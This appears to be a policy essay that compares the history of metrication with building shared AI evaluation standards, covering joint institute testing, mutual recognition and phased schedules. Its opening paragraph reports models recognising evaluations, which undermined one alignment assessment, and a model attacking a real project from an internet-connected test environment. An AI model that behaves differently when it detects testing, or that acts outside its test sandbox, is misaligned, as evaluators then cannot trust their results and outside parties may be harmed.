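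Models can also recognise tests run by independent evaluators. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. More realistic tests might help, but they can be dangerous. Mythos 5 was able to attack a real project in July because its test environment was connected to the internet. The simulations AISI used afterwards were safe but easier to recognise.

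The closest equivalent to a road test would be to monitor what models do in ordinary use. Someone would have to read or automatically scan users' conversations, which raises privacy problems. People also give models different work from month to month, so a rise in misbehaviour might mean that the model had become worse or that users had started giving it harder tasks.

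## Whether standards can be shared between countries and developers

A public institute that renews its AI tests every year could do the work for one country or share it with others. Metric countries faced a similar choice in the 1860s. Their number was growing, but the reference for the metre was a platinum bar in the French Archives, so every copy depended on France.

In 1867 the International Geodetic Association, whose members surveyed the shape of the Earth, called for an international commission to make new standards. The association had grown out of a surveying project in which Prussia was prominent and France was barely involved. According to Giunta, this prompted the French government to secure a leading role. It invited other states to Paris in August 1870 to help make copies of the French standards. When the delegates met, France and Prussia had been at war for a few weeks. Some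 foreign delegates asked the meeting to postpone firm decisions until the Germans could attend. They also wanted a new international metre instead of copies of a French one, and everyone agreed, including the French government's representative.

### A treaty that left shopkeepers alone

Twenty states sent delegates to a conference in Paris in 1875, and 17 of them, including France and Germany, signed the Metre Convention. The Convention created BIPM, an international laboratory near Paris. An international committee directed the laboratory and answered to the General Conference on Weights and Measures.

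BIPM compared a batch of new platinum-iridium metres and kilograms. In 1889 the first General Conference chose one of each as the international reference, and member states received others as national copies. BIPM measured how far each copy differed from the reference. The American kilogram was 0.039 milligrams too light, so its users could correct for that. Over the next hundred years, most of the copies became heavier than the international kilogram, typically by about 0.05 milligrams. Only repeated comparisons revealed this change, though they couldn't show whether the copies had gained mass or the original had lost it.

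Members of the Metre Convention didn't have to make their citizens use the metric system. Argentina, Denmark, Russia and the United States all signed before they had adopted it. Britain joined in 1884 but didn't decide to convert until 1965. The Netherlands was already metric when it joined in 1929. Non-metric countries also got a discount. The Convention divided BIPM's costs in proportion to population, after multiplying each member's population by three if metric units were compulsory there, by two if they were optional and by one otherwise.

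Under this arrangement, the United States received copies as a member, and from 1893 it used them as a more reliable reference for the yard and pound.

A government could join an international effort to compare AI evaluations on similar terms. It would help maintain the common methods and check its testers against those of other countries. Its legislature would decide separately whether to make testing compulsory for developers.

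### Do countries follow their neighbours?

Vera looked for signs that the metric system spread from neighbour to neighbour. Of the 125 sovereign adopters, 114 already had a metric neighbour or gained one in the same year. The median country adopted the system four years after a neighbour, and 19 countries adopted it in the same year as a neighbour. The mean delay was 16 years because a few countries waited much longer. Guyana, for example, adopted the system in 1971, a century after neighbouring Suriname.

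The short gaps fit the idea that countries wanted to match their neighbours, but they don't prove it. Seventy of the sovereign adoptions came between 1951 and 2000, many in newly independent countries that had belonged to the British Empire. Two such neighbours might have converted within a few years of each other because both had just become independent and Britain was converting too. To separate influence from shared circumstances, someone would have to check whether neighbours converted closer together in time than distant countries with similar histories.

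Regional agreements are more direct evidence. In 1910 five Central American countries chose the metric system as their common standard. Guatemala then passed its first metric law, and the other four came under pressure to carry out laws they had passed in the 1880s and 1890s. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania announced a joint conversion in 1967, and Caribbean governments decided in 1969 to convert as a group.

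The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 had no such effect, although both of the United States' partners had officially adopted the metric system. Vera uses an idea from network theory to explain why the system's spread sometimes stopped. A new practice has trouble entering a tightly connected group because its members deal mostly with others who haven't changed. The British Commonwealth was such a group until the 1960s, and the United States and countries it once administered still form one.

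The leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a standard could spread quickly among smaller countries, as the metric system did, without reaching the companies whose models most need testing. But those companies want foreign customers, and a group of countries that shared a rule would be a larger market to lose than any one of them.

### Three rounds of joint testing

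The nearest AI counterpart to BIPM is NAAIMES, the network of government institutes that issued the July 2026 testing guide. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. Its members have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test together.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | How far results agreed |
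|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (US, UK and Singapore) | One model on school maths and reading | Maths scores more than 5 points apart, then 1.6 after corrections; reading scores 9.4 points apart |
| February 2025 (nine institutes) | Two models' safeguards in ten languages | An AI judge and human markers disagreed on over 5% of answers in six languages |
| July 2025 (nine institutes) | AI agents, on fraud and data leaks in nine languages and on hacking | AI judges and humans disagreed on 15% to 41% of the fraud and leak tasks, depending on the judge and language |

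In the first exercise, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), all three institutes gave the same model the same maths problems. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, they found that the gap in their scores came from using different methods to extract the final answer and different limits on answer length. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after it corrected this.

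The gap in the reading scores, by contrast, came from deliberate choices, so there was no error to correct. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time on its instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. The American score was 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain.

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually did, but slightly less well than in English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran the tests. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its verdicts. The model's verdicts differed from theirs on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu answers.

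In a typical disagreement, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model gave practical advice and a warning about the law. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. Most languages had only a few human markers, and they sometimes changed their minds on a second reading, so human judgement is not a fixed reference either.

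Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, were harder to mark. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on which the human markers disagreed, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some markers forced every result into "pass" or "fail", while others often chose "not applicable".

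The hacking tests were easier to mark, since an agent either solved the puzzle or didn't. British, European and Australian testers agreed on a common set-up and varied one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped. The choice of benchmark mattered most. A standard may therefore not have to fix every setting, but the testers used only two models and two benchmarks, too few to show which settings they can safely leave open.

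The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, though it is still a member. All three exercises used mostly public questions, so they show little about whether governments would share secret ones. The network's guide covers only tests that a program or model can mark. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. AISI says members plan to work on agents next.

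### Committees and declarations

Europe's main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have a more formal role. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has approved for the AI Act, regulators presume that the company meets the corresponding legal duty. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to prove compliance some other way.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and risk management, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, partly because their committees began work before the EU finished the Act in 2024 and so didn't know exactly what the law would say. The committees also had to reach consensus among experts from more than 30 countries. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the most delayed standards by letting them skip a final vote. That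 saved time but somewhat weakened the consensus that gives a standard its authority.

The international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. It is one of the few places where American, Chinese and European experts can agree on technical language. Its best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but not how its models score. The standard also deals largely with risks to the organisation's own aims, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. European committees therefore drafted a separate standard for the Act.

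The newest effort is a political agreement, the Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on November 9, 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as a framework for cooperation. The signatories promise common technical standards and evaluation methods for frontier models. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and results.

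Published versions of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and leaves the declaration open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. The French and Dutch texts include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

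*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussions. It also reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. The declaration sets no common risk limits and no date for the promised framework, and it requires developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Metre Convention didn't compel shopkeepers to use metric units either, but it gave its members a laboratory, a budget and a set of metal bars to serve as standards of length.

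### What countries would gain, and what stands in the way

Common methods would save a lot of work. Suppose eight developers each release three models a year, and ten governments each want a two-week evaluation of every model. That makes 240 evaluations a year, enough to occupy ten teams full time. If the governments shared the results of one evaluation per model, a single team could do the work. The other nine teams could then look for risks that nobody is testing for yet, which matters because independent evaluators are scarce.

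Common methods would also make it harder for developers to choose the easiest regime. The AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based, but a company can still release a model first where the rules are lightest, then use its success there to argue that stricter countries are holding their citizens back. If governments required the same evaluation, the company would lose much of that advantage.

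However, any fault in a shared test affects everyone who uses it. The three institutes found the problem in their maths scores only because each had run the same test separately. Some duplication is therefore worthwhile, as it was when BIPM kept comparing kilograms that were supposed to be identical.

Rivalry is a harder obstacle. France and Germany could share a kilogram soon after a war because it gave neither an advantage over the other. But a good test of hacking or biological weapons skills may reveal which attacks a government fears and how much its own experts know. A rival's developers could also train their models on it. AISI reports that the Canadian AI institute recommends being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive questions. This would work well among allies, but the United States and China would probably share less, perhaps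 only the rules for reporting a result.

Societies also disagree about what a model should do. Canadian markers in the language exercise received prompts meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright. One involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada, so a helpful answer was lawful there. Vij and colleagues also found that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, whose speakers may consider them impolite. A marker who looked for the words "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals in these languages.

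This is a good reason not to have one world standard for acceptable speech. It is a much weaker objection to a shared test of whether a model can break into a computer network, because whether the network was breached doesn't depend on culture. Governments could also share a measurement and still disagree about what to do with it. One might ban a model that another allows with precautions, much as countries that all use kilometres set different speed limits.

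Large companies may turn common standards to their own advantage, because they can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings and they know which requirements they already meet. If a standard evaluation costs $500,000, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 10% for one that earns $5 million. Small companies therefore have reason to worry about who writes the standard. But ten different national evaluations would hurt them more than a single shared one, because a large company can hire staff to deal with each country. Legislators can exempt small developers, as the American state laws largely do, and pay for independent experts to attend the committees.

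### Accepting each other's results

Mutual recognition is a middle course in which governments keep their own laws but accept one another's test results. Chemical regulation has worked this way since 1981, when the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept each other's safety data. If a qualified laboratory in Japan tests a pesticide by an agreed method, the German authorities can't demand that the company repeat the test, though they can still ban the pesticide. The OECD estimates that the system saves governments and industry more than €300 million a year, and non-members such as India and South Africa have joined it.

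To do the same for AI, governments would need several things:

- **An agreed method.** They could share one test or decide which national tests count as equivalent.
- **Competent testers.** Someone would have to inspect each institute or company that runs evaluations and be able to withdraw its recognition.
- **Regular comparisons.** Testers would run the same reference models and explain any differences.
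- **Proof of which model they tested.** A result for one version, with its safeguards on, may not apply to the version on sale in another country.
- **An expiry date.** A pesticide doesn't change after its test, but developers update models and users find new ways to use them.

Laboratories' standard test of whether two results agree is to divide the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. A ratio above 1 suggests that something other than chance separates the results. After the corrections in the first joint exercise, Britain reported a maths score of 94.8% ± 0.6 and the United States reported 96.4% ± 0.5. The difference is 1.6 points and the combined uncertainty is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8, so the ratio is about 2 and the scores fail the test.

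That calculation assumes that the ± figures are ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. If they are standard errors, which are about half as wide, the laboratories would have to double them before calculating the ratio, which would then be about 1, on the borderline. Two governments therefore have to agree on what "±" means before they can recognise each other's results.

Checking the testers can take longer than negotiating the agreement. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories. The arrangement did not start working until 2017, and American officials finished assessing every EU country's inspectors only in 2019. An AI agreement that took so long would have to recognise testers and procedures rather than particular tests, which would be long out of date by then.

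Mutual recognition can also bring back the problem of developers choosing the easiest regime. If every government accepts results from ten countries, a developer will be tempted to use the one with the least demanding testers. Chemical regulators limit this risk by inspecting laboratories and reviewing one another's inspection programmes. AI institutes could also repeat a random sample of evaluations, so that lenient testers would risk being caught.

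Governments that refuse to exchange secret test questions could still compare their tests. Each could run its own hacking test on the same dozen open-weight models and publish only the resulting ranking. If the rankings closely matched, each government would have some reason to trust the other's result for a new model. The evidence would be weaker for a model far more capable than any of the dozen, because two tests that rank weaker models similarly might still rank stronger ones differently.

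## A phased schedule for AI evaluation standards

Governments that compare their tests on the same models will eventually have to decide when a shared method is good enough to require. The hypothetical schedule below applies a metric-style timetable to AI to find where metrication stops being a useful guide. No government has proposed it. It covers only tests of hacking ability, which are easier to mark than most. Month 0 is the day the law passes.

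| Stage | Months | Condition for moving on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common reporting format | 0 to 6 | Nine in ten published results contain everything an outsider needs to repeat the test | A public measurement institute |
| 2. Old and new methods reported together | 6 to 18 | For at least four of five models, two laboratories' scores differ by no more than 5 points | The institute |
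| 3. Cut-off date | From month 18, or month 24 at the latest | None, since the law fixes the latest date | The legislature |
| 4. Renewal of the tasks | Every 12 months, with a 3-month overlap | Old and new tasks rank the same reference models in the same order | The institute |

In stage 1, developers keep their own tests but report every result in the same form, giving the model version, tools, number of attempts, scoring rule and range of uncertainty. Australia's metrication board similarly had technical standards rewritten before each industry converted. France neglected this step and caused confusion by letting people call a kilogram a "pound".

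Stage 2 resembles India's overlap of up to three years, after which the old weights became illegal. Britain's imperial price labels are a warning, because governments kept postponing their end date and eventually removed it.

After the cut-off, only the common method counts when a developer has to show that its model is below a danger threshold, though the developer may still run and publish other tests. New Zealand's two dates for shops support this stage, and Britain's withdrawal of its draft orders in 1978 shows how it can fail. According to the Metrication Board, South Africa's government wanted to use legislation only to consolidate changes that had already happened and to stop people returning to the old units. It also agreed to compensate traders for converting their scales and petrol pumps. From November 1977, all trade in South Africa had to be in metric units.

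Stage 4 draws more on the laboratories behind the metrication laws than on the laws themselves. Those laboratories kept comparing their kilogram standards long after the treaty. Europe's change of car emissions test is a warning, because some manufacturers appeared to exploit the change.

The institute judges whether laboratories agree, but does not run the tests or write the procedure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy recommend a similar separation between writing specifications, building shared testing tools and carrying out evaluations. AI companies could pay for the tools, but not for defining "safe" or "tested". The three compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

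### One developer's path through the schedule

Larkfield, an invented developer, says that its model solves 31% of a set of hacking tasks. The reporting format requires it to add that the model had one attempt at each task, with its safeguards against misuse switched on. Readers can then see that a determined attacker might solve many more of the tasks with the model.

The common method allows three attempts, with safeguards off. In stage 2, laboratory A gets 62% and laboratory B gets 47%, a gap of 15 points when the limit is 5. The institute published that limit before testing began, so nobody can change it to suit the results. The institute checks both laboratories' records and finds that A left internet access on, which let the model look up published solutions to some tasks, and that B's software stopped long attempts too early. The standards committee adds a rule on each point, and both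 laboratories start again. A's score falls to 57% and B's rises to 53%, which leaves a gap of 4 points.

Suppose the law will require extra security for any model that scores 60% or more, and that the higher of the two laboratories' scores counts. A's original result would have put Larkfield's model over the threshold, but the corrected one puts it under. Larkfield therefore has good reason to help find A's mistake. It has no reason to point out B's, which made the model look less dangerous, so the institute has to look for errors that lower a score as well as errors that raise it.

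During the overlap, Larkfield publishes its own figure of 31% beside the laboratories' results. If it had switched to the common method alone, its model would have looked nearly twice as dangerous as before, while its rivals' models would have looked unchanged. British carpet shops had the same problem with the square metre, because a carpet's price per square metre is higher than its price per square yard. Requiring every developer to publish both figures for the same year removes most of this problem.

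From month 18, the 31% figure no longer has any legal use. A year later, the institute introduces new tasks and runs five reference models on both the old and new sets. It finds that 60% on the old tasks corresponds to 45% on the new ones, so 45% becomes the threshold. Larkfield's model scores 42%, still below the threshold.

### Whether five points is a realistic limit

The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its partners got their maths scores to within 1.6 points of one another in the first joint exercise. Scores on tests of agents vary much more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tool-using tasks with an unchanged set-up. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

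The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or about 7.6 points. Two laboratories with identical procedures would therefore differ by more than the five-point limit about half the time, and even Larkfield's first gap of 15 points could just barely be due to chance. If each laboratory averages nine runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 2.5 points, and their results would exceed the limit by chance only about once in 20 comparisons. Part of the noise came from an AI judge that wrote new marking criteria for every run, so a procedure with fixed criteria might need fewer runs.

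Laboratories can also agree on a total while disagreeing on individual tasks. When an AI judge marked the same answers twice in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the total moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. When the judge returned only a label, the total fell by 4.09 points, which would use up most of the limit. The institute should therefore compare laboratories' results on each task as well as their totals.

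A harder choice concerns the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by 26.7 points, or four tasks out of 15. Repeating a test could move a score by about half as much. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, and the lowest was very uncertain.

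If the common method specifies a single scaffold, laboratories' results will agree more closely, but models that suit that scaffold will score higher than they should. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using several scaffolds when the aim is to judge the model itself. That is sensible for a legal threshold, but each extra scaffold requires another set of runs.

### What the tests would cost

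Published figures mostly cover API fees, the charges for using a model over the internet.

| Work | Fees |
|---|---|
| One run of 300 web tasks, depending on the model and scaffold | $166 to about $800 |
| One run of SWE-bench Verified with GPT 5.2 Codex | $225 |
| The same test using a fifth of the tasks | $47 |
| An automated search for faults in a 500-task benchmark | $200 to $400 |

The first row comes from *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which excludes the cost of hosting the test websites. Larkfield's two laboratories would each need nine runs before the procedure changed and nine afterwards. At *WebArena-Pro*'s prices, those 36 runs would cost between $6,000 and $29,000. A large developer could easily afford this, but *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that dozens of runs at a few hundred dollars each make frequent testing too expensive for many practitioners.

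Laboratories could save money by running fewer tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) estimated the full SWE-bench Verified score to within 0.8 percentage points from a selected fifth of the tasks. That would be accurate enough for routine checks, but the full test is worth the extra money for a model close to a legal threshold. The last row, from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that an institute could afford to look for faulty tasks before every renewal.

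Fees are probably a small part of the total cost. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)'s $15 million budget is too little to assess models systematically. Yet that would pay the fees for nearly 19,000 runs even at *WebArena-Pro*'s highest price. Most of the expense must come from specialist staff, secure computers and test design, which the estimates in the table leave out.

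### Published proposals for phasing in tests

The closest published plan is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. It proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown its testing to be "effective and robust", models would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) calls the voluntary start politically astute, because the Trump administration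 has repeatedly rejected licensing.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes first giving CAISI permanent legal authority, money and staff. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, sets more dates. The government would write the main regulations within 180 days, and large developers would need published frameworks and outside audits within a year. The largest would also need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, which would report at least every six months. The assessment requirement would start one year after the government licensed the first assessor able to take on a client. Each assessor would propose its own benchmarks, but officials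 could order a further assessment to reproduce a finding, which is a limited version of stage 2.

Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers test their own models and begin regularly engaging an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, though it accepts that a mature group of evaluators does not yet exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes starting with government testing and gradually moving the work to approved private organisations if a healthy market develops.

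| Plan | What makes independent testing compulsory | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The tests are "effective and robust" | None |
| OpenAI | CAISI has enough expertise and capacity | None |
| *FRONTIER Act* | One year has passed since the first suitable licence | None |
| Anthropic | Six months have passed since enactment | Month 6 |
| Invented schedule | Laboratories agree within 5 points | Month 24 |

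Hassabis and OpenAI are right to want capable testers in place before tests become compulsory, but neither gives a number or a date that would let an outsider tell whether the standards body or CAISI was ready. The rules would also cover OpenAI and Hassabis's company. In 1866 Congress similarly permitted metric units and put off making them compulsory, which it never did.

### If AI moves faster than the schedule

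The common method gains legal force 18 months after the law passes, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after the same length of time. The first set of common tasks could be useless by then, and the five-point condition would not reveal it. Two laboratories that score every model at 97% or 98% agree closely only because the test has become too easy. Stage 2 therefore needs a second condition, for example that the scores of the strongest and weakest of the five models differ by at least 20 points.

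The institute can replace worn-out tasks during stage 2 without starting again, because the reporting format, the rules on tools and attempts, and the comparisons between laboratories can all be kept. Hassabis suggests renewing tests perhaps every quarter. With a three-month overlap, developers would always be running two tests, so faster renewal requires either shorter overlaps or weaker links between old and new scores.

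A phased schedule works poorly for abilities that nobody thought to test. Metrication boards never had that problem, because the quantities being measured stayed the same throughout the conversion. When a model does something unexpected and dangerous, a regulator will have to rely on evaluators' judgement until someone has built a test.

### If a condition is never met

Canada shows how a timetable can lapse. In May 1979 it issued regulations for converting food shops' scales by the end of 1981. Within a year, the Metrication Board reported that Canada had postponed the programme for "a minimum of one year", with no maximum. A few years later the Canadian government suspended enforcement of its metric rules.

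An AI developer that expects a bad score under the common method would gain from a similar delay. It could dispute every result or give the two laboratories slightly different versions of its model. The invented schedule therefore allows only one six-month extension. After that, the cut-off applies even if the laboratories still disagree, and the higher score counts. If Larkfield had obstructed the repairs, A's score of 62% would have stood, along with the extra security it required.

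A cut-off like this could force a company to take precautions only because a laboratory forgot to turn off internet access. The European Union chose to postpone its high-risk rules when the technical standards were late. A legislature is more likely to keep to its date if a wrong score has bearable consequences, so requiring extra security is a better default than banning release.

OpenAI's plan has the opposite default. If CAISI doesn't finish an evaluation in time, even because it lacks staff, the developer may release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology observes in its markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would then bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, so a government could make it ineffective by cutting the budget. Under the *FRONTIER Act* as introduced, the continuing assessments would never start if officials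 never licensed an assessor. Adding "and in any case within three years" would prevent this, provided the government had a way to carry out the assessments itself.

### If the danger cannot wait

Britain could take decades to go metric because pricing carpet by the yard put nobody in danger. An AI model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers may do harm before two laboratories have agreed on a procedure for evaluating it. Sexton points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and wants mandatory vetting for the most powerful AI models too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", but they don't regard the open questions as reasons to delay.

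Suppose a regulator requires an independent test of every covered model from month 6 and leaves comparability for later. Larkfield hires laboratory B, whose software still stops long attempts early, and gets 47%. A rival with a slightly weaker model hires laboratory A, which still has its internet access on, and gets 60%. If the 60% threshold already applied, only the rival would have to pay for extra security, despite having the weaker model. Larkfield would also hire B again next year. Anthropic calls this risk "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random.

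| Use of the results | With testing at once | After laboratories agree |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a dangerous ability and requiring the developer to deal with it | Yes | Yes |
| Checking a developer's public statements | Yes | Yes |
| Training evaluators on real models | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking developers | No | Roughly |
| Applying one numerical threshold to all | Not fairly | Yes, with a margin for error |

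The first three rows strongly support testing immediately. If an evaluator watches a model break into a realistic practice network, the regulator can demand a remedy without knowing how a rival would have scored. The order of steps in metrication is a poor guide here, because an inspector of weights could do little until he had a standard weight to compare with the grocer's.

The history of metrication offers some guidance on thresholds. A regulator that starts testing immediately should wait to attach automatic penalties to a score until laboratories can reproduce it. It should still require the common reporting format from the first day, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a year later how many attempts a model had or which tools it used. Without those details, early results could not be linked to later ones.

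Existing laws should also stay in force while the new system is being developed. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could remove the state laws before the federal tests work. If a country had banned the pound weight before its shops could buy metric scales, they could not have lawfully sold potatoes by weight. If Congress made the same mistake with AI, developers could keep releasing models without effective state or federal checks.
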